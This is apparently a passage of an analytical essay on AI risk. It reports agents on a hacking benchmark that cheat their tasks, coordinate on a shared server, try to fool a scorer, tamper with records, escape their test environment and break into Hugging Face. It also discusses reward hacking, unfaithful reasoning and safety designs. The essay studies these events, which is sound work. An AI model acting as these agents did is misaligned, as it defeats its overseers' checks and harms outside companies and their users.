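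Some of the tasks appear to have been impossible. According to OpenAI's August technical report, 198 of them had never been solved by any model. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered they could leave messages for each other on a shared server that supplied software. The unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of those they discussed there.

OpenAI also let in outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents sending more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer code for any task without doing the task. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded from it that an automatic scorer would examine their records and fail any agent that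 had cheated. They spent the next few days trying to fool the scorer.

On 11 July, about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mostly to learn how the scorer worked. They broke into parts of the company's live systems and copied private data. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, and OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents a week later.

**Memory.** The agents' weights were fixed, so they had to keep what they learned during the test in their context windows or on the message board. The agent that started the board sent its notes to a newer agent, which had the same task and more time left. Technical faults sometimes reset an agent to an earlier state, so agents began saving notes on the board to avoid losing them. METR judges that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could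 not have reached alone.

This is strong evidence that shared notes can replace continual learning for several days. But the model's weights also contributed. OpenAI found that agents had improvised ways to communicate during the research model's training, and that the training had reinforced the habit. The model probably already had the idea of a message board when the test began, and used the board to store the details.

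**Planning.** The newer agent became a coordinator and divided the problem of fooling the scorer into three projects: changing the programs that the agents had to attack, changing the agents' records, and interfering with the scorer itself. It sent out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that received them often passed on parts of the work. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to the coordinator. Agents also developed rules for pausing or vetoing jobs. They planned in the text they wrote to themselves and each other, as nobody had given them a separate planning module.

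The agents made some mistakes. One gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky step, received no reply and went ahead. The group's biggest mistake was about the scorer. OpenAI had never set up the check the agents were trying to evade, so they could have submitted their answer codes on the first day and received full marks. A better world model would have removed their main reason for attacking Hugging Face, although people usually think a poor world model makes a system less dangerous.

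**Motive.** The investigators had an AI system label the reasons 100 agents gave as they joined the attack. It found that 97 were looking for information about the scorer or access to it, 89 were looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators didn't check the labels in detail.

The agents did not behave as if they had a drive to survive. Several volunteered for experiments that would probably end their own run or make them fail their task, so that the others could learn something. Many of them had already concluded that they could not pass, so they gave up little, but a creature with a strong survival instinct would not have reasoned this way.

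The agents' written reasoning is strong evidence against Fortune's (2026) suggestion in July that the models may not have considered their work cheating. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another called the attack malicious and did not take part, and a third refused to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. By late August, OpenAI was describing the actions as misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks. The agents' dishonesty was aimed at the scorer. Greenblatt (2026) writes in his summary of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

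OpenAI traces the motive to training. One task required an agent to recreate a program without seeing it. The agent found a way to copy the original, submitted the copy and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. Such cheating increased over the training runs that contributed to the research model. Persistence added to the problem, since agents with more time to reason were more likely to join the message board. Together, a trained tendency to seek a pass mark, great persistence and a habit of cooperating seem enough to explain the attack without any human-like drive.

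An important weakness of this account is that it relies on GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis of the records, which were too long for people to read. That model had supplied about 5 per cent of the agents involved, and the investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. METR warns that the account may be too charitable to the agents or make them seem more impressive than they were.

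### Does it matter what the agents really were?

This incident is hard to describe without words such as "wanted" and "concluded", and researchers disagree about whether those words literally apply to language models.

The computer scientist Peter Denning believes machines will never think like people, because much of what people understand comes from their bodies and their lives with others and is never put into words. He also thinks they may do serious harm. These claims are compatible, since the agents that broke into a company in July may have done so without a human understanding of what a company is.

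Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argued in 2023 that a language model is best seen as playing a role. Their example was a guessing game in which the model says it has thought of an object and the user asks questions about it. If the user gives up and asks for the answer several times from the same point, the model may name a different object each time, each consistent with its earlier replies. Unlike a person, it had never settled on one object. On this reading, the July agents were continuing a story about a band of hackers, and some of their messages do sound like part of such a story. An agent that discovered the board wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board".

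Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued instead in *Science* in 2025 that large models are cultural and social technologies, like writing, libraries, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. A library can change a society without having plans of its own.

Others think the goals are real. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argued in 2025 that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. A more cautious version follows Daniel Dennett, who held that a system has a goal if treating it as having one is the best way to predict its behavior. People predict a chess program's next move by assuming it is trying to win, and the same method works well for agents that spent days trying one way after another to fool a scorer.

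The damage already done is the same under any of these readings. Hugging Face had to replace the same stolen credentials whether its attackers had desires or were playing a part. Shanahan and his co-authors themselves warned that a system that only acts out a wish to survive could do as much harm as a person who really has one. The tests of hacking and persuasion measure what a system can do, so their results are valid under any of these readings.

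The readings lead to different predictions about how the agents behave when circumstances change. If the agents were playing a role, changing the setup they start from should change their behaviour. After the incident, OpenAI repeated the ExploitGym test with the instructions and software it uses in its products, and found that the tendency to break into other systems could fall by a factor of more than 100. This fits the role-play view well, but someone who thinks the agents had real goals could also have predicted a fall, because instructions specify what an agent should aim for.

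A better test is to keep the instructions the same and block the agent's route. An agent with a stable goal should look for another route, while a role-player might just as easily write a scene in which the character gives up. The agents in July usually looked for another route. This is only moderate evidence that they had stable goals, because training had rewarded persistence and a role-player playing a stubborn character would also persist.

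If models are cultural technologies, they should mostly recombine what people have already recorded. The agents' mailboxes, vetoes and signed messages fit this view, since people invented all of these long ago. The agents also found previously unknown software flaws, which the view has more trouble explaining, though combining old methods may be enough to find a new flaw.

The readings also suggest different remedies. If the trouble lies in the role, developers should change the instructions and the characters that a model learns to play. If the agents had goals, developers should first correct the rewards that produced those goals. Farrell and his co-authors would probably focus more on the company and ask why it kept running the tests after things had started to go wrong.

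### What may limit the harm

It is reasonable to think that missing abilities will limit such harm. By the end of the period the investigators studied, the agents had found no general way to fool the scorer. Their group was also fragile. Early on 12 July, many agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators of the attack, probably because something outside had ended their runs. Activity then fell sharply. The agents could not keep themselves running, and a group of human criminals would not normally vanish in this way.

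But the group's notes outlasted it. OpenAI reports that on 19 July, agents running a different internal model found material earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the shared server. So a system without lasting memory of its own can benefit from what its predecessors learned, unless someone finds and deletes the record.

The inability to do physical work is a stronger limit. None of these agents could handle a test tube, and the biology trial shows how much work novices still have to do after they get advice. This limit protects people more from a machine acting alone than from a skilled person using one. It also does little to prevent harm done entirely on computers.

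People also supplied much of the access, which is the last point in favour of the limits. OpenAI gave its agents a shared server and shared credentials, let some of them run for days and turned off safeguards. Hugging Face users had left credentials exposed on the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In late June, for example, staff traced an alert to ExploitGym agents that were using the server as a message board, and advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the server failed under the agents' activity, and OpenAI found that the agents had taken control of it. The company replaced the server and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

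OpenAI never meant to give these agents internet access. They got it by exploiting a flaw unknown to the server's makers. More careful people could clearly have prevented this attack, but a rule that dangerous systems must not have access is only as reliable as the software that enforces it, and these models were being tested on finding flaws in software.

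## Designs that leave out goals or agency

OpenAI tried to keep its agents off the internet, but they found a way to reach it. A designer could instead try to build a system that has no reason to get around such restrictions, or one whose reasons people can read and correct.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and ways to act on the world. The paper proposes a system called Scientist AI, which has intelligence but no goals and can act only by reporting probabilities. It defines a goal as a preference for one outcome over another. A program that labels photographs according to the evidence has no such preference, but it would have one if it artificially gave cats twice as much weight as dogs.

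Suppose someone asks whether a new drug will pass its next trial. In the version of the design that Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) set out in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, the system would work roughly like this:

1. Before training, software separates facts from claims. A press release saying that the drug works becomes "the company said that the drug works", while direct measurements and proofs count as facts.
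2. The system proposes explanations for what it has read, such as that the company is exaggerating. "The drug works" has to be among them, so the system must judge whether the claim is true and not just whether people would repeat it.
3. It estimates the probability of each explanation and averages their predictions.
4. The same predictor then acts as a guardrail. It estimates how much giving the answer would raise the chance of some specified harm, and the system stays silent if the increase is above a set limit.

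With invented numbers, suppose the drug works with probability 0.6. It would pass the trial with probability 0.9 if it works and 0.1 if it doesn't. The answer is then:

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

Scientist AI's main safety feature is how it would be trained. It would learn from a fixed collection of data, and its developers would never reward or select a version for the effects of its answers. Predictions can have effects because people act on them. For example, if a system predicts that a bank will fail, customers may read the prediction and withdraw their money, causing the bank to fail. If developers rewarded the system for predictions that came true, it could learn to choose predictions for their effects. Scientist AI could still predict that publishing such a forecast would start a run on the bank.

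A neural network might nevertheless acquire a goal that nobody rewarded, and adjust its answers to serve it. The 2026 paper replies that serious harm would take many false answers that fit together, such as repeatedly rating the steps of a dangerous plan as safe. Bengio and colleagues prove that:

chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R and C together limit the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. If randomly initialised predictors are sorted by how badly they do on the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of performance. C is the most by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

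The argument depends on C and R being small, which the proof does not establish. Coordinated errors are rare among random errors, but a single hidden goal could produce all of them at once, and training often finds things that are rare among random networks. For example, hardly any random network makes legal moves in Othello, but a trained one does. That network learned to do so because training rewarded legal moves, whereas nothing in Scientist AI's training would reward deception. This difference partly answers the objection, and measurements from a trained system would make the answer much stronger.

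Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit organisation in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop the design. The original plan was to turn an existing language model into a guardrail first and train a complete Scientist AI from scratch later. Progress so far is mostly theoretical. The 2026 paper specifies what the software that separates facts from claims must achieve, but gives no finished algorithm. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes experiments to test the proof's assumptions, and acknowledges that the proof doesn't cover deliberate misuse or isolated honest mistakes.

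LawZero's *Research* page also lists an experiment on existing open models. Researchers disturbed each model's internal activity while it read one sentence, and the models could easily tell which sentence was affected. One of the disturbances resembles a common training technique, so a model might be able to tell when it is being trained. The experiment is a useful warning about ordinary language models, but it doesn't test Scientist AI.

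### Comprehensive AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questioned the assumption that a very capable AI has to be a single mind with goals. He proposed comprehensive AI services, in which many separate systems each do a limited job. According to the Alignment Forum's *AI Services (CAIS)*, a service delivers a bounded result using bounded resources in a bounded time.

Suppose a city wants a new bus timetable. One service forecasts passenger numbers, another drafts timetables to fit the forecast, and a third checks them against the budget. Officials choose a timetable, and a fourth service publishes it. If no existing service can do one of these jobs, researchers define the problem, the range of possible solutions and a measure of success, then use an optimisation method to produce a new service. Other services can help with that research, so the whole arrangement can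 be generally intelligent even if no single service is.

A forecasting service that finishes in an hour has no long-term goal that a shutdown tomorrow would disrupt. People can also inspect what one service passes to the next. EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI Services* quotes Drexler describing agents as one class of product, which progress doesn't depend on.

Current systems partly match this picture. An agent loop can split a job among separate copies of a language model, each with its own instructions, tools and budget, and each copy stops after returning its result. But Drexler wrote before general-purpose language models were widespread, and his report can easily be read as a forecast of many specialised systems, each developed for its own task. Today one model might do the forecasting, drafting and checking. This fits the definition, since a general model can do a limited job. But copies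 of the same model may share blind spots, which makes them less useful as checks on each other.

The July attack on Hugging Face is a harder case for Drexler. Each of OpenAI's agents had one task and a limited run, but together they kept up a project that outlasted many of those runs. Drexler's defenders can fairly reply that these were persistent agents trained to get results, and that nobody had approved the messages passing between them. The attack therefore doesn't refute the proposal, but it shows that limiting each agent doesn't limit the whole system unless someone also controls how the agents communicate.

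### LeCun's fixed guardrails

LeCun's design keeps goals, but puts them in separate cost functions and makes some of them permanent. In slides for a talk, LeCun (2023) distinguishes a task objective, which measures how far the system is from its goal, from guardrail objectives, which are there for safety and can't be changed. The system searches for the plan with the lowest predicted total of both kinds of cost. It evaluates every plan this way before acting, so a user can't remove the guardrails with a cleverly worded request.

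The weakness is that the guardrails are applied only to the predicted future. Suppose a robot has to carry boiling water across a kitchen where a child is playing. The task cost is the time in seconds, and the guardrail cost is 100 times the predicted chance of scalding someone. The real chance is 20 per cent on the short route and zero on the long one.

| Predicted chance of scalding on the short route | Cost of short route | Cost of long route | Robot's choice |
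|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (correct) | 10 + 20 = 30 | 20 + 0 = 20 | Long |
| 1% (the model misses the child) | 10 + 1 = 11 | 20 + 0 = 20 | Short |

The guardrail is the same in both rows. A strict rule against any plan with a risk above 5 per cent would fail in the same way, although it would stop the robot from accepting a high predicted risk in exchange for a faster journey.

Searching through many plans makes such errors more likely to matter. If 1,000 plans are equally fast and equally dangerous, and the world model misses the danger in only one of them, the robot will choose that one. Rare accidents are a particular problem because even a competent agent can badly misjudge them. LeCun also wants the world model to ignore unpredictable details, and it could learn to ignore one that matters for safety. In a published conversation, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discussed using predictive models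 to choose actions in medicine and industry, where a missed side effect could do as much harm as a missed child.

Even if the model predicts perfectly, somebody has to write a function that recognises harm. Byrnes argues in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that nobody knows how to write one. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* also notes that LeCun leaves the guardrails unspecified, but says his design should be easier to inspect than most because it plans explicitly with a model that only predicts.

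LeCun expects engineers to build in safeguards, and engineers can probably improve these against harms that show up in tests. Harms that the world model can't foresee will be harder to guard against, because the robot's plan will look safe until the accident happens.

### Goals in ordinary language

Another proposal is to keep the goals but store them where people can read them. The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023) that agents built around language models are safer than other kinds because their beliefs, desires and plans are written as sentences.

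Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town whose inhabitants are language-model agents. Each agent starts with a written description of its job, relationships and goals. The program records what the agent observes, and the language model scores these memories for importance and draws general conclusions from them. The model then uses the relevant memories and conclusions to plan the agent's day, and it can revise the plan as things happen. One inhabitant, Sam Moore, decided to run in a local election, and by the end of the day everyone in town was talking about his chances.

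Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini contrast language agents with systems trained only by reward. Researchers tried to teach one such system to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones by rewarding it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to turn the red brick over. Another system, which had learned to open chests with keys, kept collecting keys when it already had more than enough. People can tell a language agent what to do, and its language model already encodes the fact that keys are for opening chests. If the agent plans something dangerous, people can read the plan and stop it.

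They illustrate the benefit with the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of the risk that people lose control of AGI, with catastrophic results. He multiplied the probabilities that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones, that some systems then seek power, that this permanently disempowers humanity, and that the result is a catastrophe:

0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.10

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini divide the first and third numbers by ten and halve the second:

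0.04 × 0.325 × 0.04 × 0.95 ≈ 0.0005

The risk falls from 10 per cent to 0.05 per cent, or to 1.9 per cent with smaller reductions. The arithmetic is correct, but the sizes of the reductions are based on judgement, not measurements.

Their argument holds only if the written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reports what led to the action. They knew of a 2023 study by Miles Turpin and colleagues in which models changed their answers because of a hint from the user and then justified the new answers without mentioning the hint. They were not very worried, partly because they could not reproduce the result with GPT-4.

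Later experiments were less reassuring. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers put hints into questions. When a model had evidently used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned it in only 25 per cent of cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent.

Two investigations from 2026 suggest that a model's written reasoning is a poor guide to everything that influenced a single answer, but a fairly good guide to a plan that takes days. In Anthropic's J-space experiments, steps and suspicions that the models never wrote down affected what they did. In the July attack that METR investigated, the agents wrote openly about cheating, lacking permission and even altering their own records. Training can make written reasoning less reliable, even for long plans. OpenAI reported in 2025 that a model penalised for writing about cheating learned to cheat without writing about it.

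Readable plans protect people only if somebody reads them in time and acts on them. OpenAI let its test continue after staff noticed the agents' message board.

The July attack is more damaging to the claim that people can set an agent's goals just by writing them down. Training had rewarded cheating, and the agents kept cheating despite English instructions that at least one of them had understood. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had recommended language agents as an alternative to training agents by reward, but the leading agents of 2026 are language agents trained partly by reward.

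An agent that reliably follows instructions would also follow a criminal's. Kirk-Giannini has answered this objection by saying that the original argument was only about people losing control of AI.

### Would people turn tools into agents anyway?

Scientist AI and Drexler's services would lower the risk only if people were content with systems that answer questions or do limited jobs. The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people won't be content with such systems. A tool, in this sense, works out what to do and shows a person the answer, as Google Maps does with a route, while an agent also acts on the answer.

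Part of his argument is economic. If a person's checks take half the time a job needs, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed. People may also stop adding anything useful. When people played chess contests with the help of programs, they improved the play at first, but from about 2007 games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square.

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a system has to find the lowest of 1,024 temperature settings that will melt a material. If it can choose which settings to test, it can start in the middle and halve the range each time, and it needs only 10 tests. It will probably need many hundreds if it receives results for random settings instead.

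This second argument is weaker against Scientist AI than against a tool that only waits for data. Bengio and colleagues point out in the 2025 paper that a scientist could use a predictor's probabilities to design informative experiments, and so get much of the benefit without an agent. Language models also learned most of what they know from a fixed collection of text. But their later development supports Gwern's economic argument. Developers put these models into agent loops and trained them to complete tasks because, as If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Aren't AIs just tools?* observes, customers wanted agents.

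A short program can turn a predictor into an agent. The program prompts the predictor for what a skilled person with a certain goal would probably do next, carries out the answer, adds the result to the next prompt and repeats. The 2025 paper concedes that someone could do this with Scientist AI, even by accident. It suggests using a second copy of Scientist AI to block dangerous answers, but says that laws and treaties would also be needed.

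The loop is an objection to relying on people to keep to the design. The predictor inside it still has no goals, because the goal comes from whoever wrote the program. A correct proof that the predictor has no hidden agenda could still give no protection against that person. Similarly, Gwern's argument doesn't contradict Drexler's proposal. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes Drexler as saying he assumes that concerns about agents are important. But the argument does suggest that a world of services would contain many agents.

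*Tools want to become agents* points out that if someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal, the best plan may be to let the tool act, since it is probably its owner's most capable resource. The tool could recommend this without any hidden motive, but its owner would still have to agree. Gwern also worries that a very capable tool could contain planning processes that develop dangerous goals of their own, and notes that GPT-3 imitated agents well after learning only to predict text. Scientist AI separates claims from facts partly to avoid this kind of imitation, but only tests on a trained system could show whether that works.

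Using Scientist AI as a guardrail depends less on people giving up agents than its other uses do, because an AI company could keep its agents and let the predictor veto their most dangerous actions. But Bengio and colleagues say the guardrail has to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, so its builders would have to keep pace with companies that are spending far more. LawZero is also researching ways to extend its predictor into an agent, but its safety proof doesn't cover such an agent.
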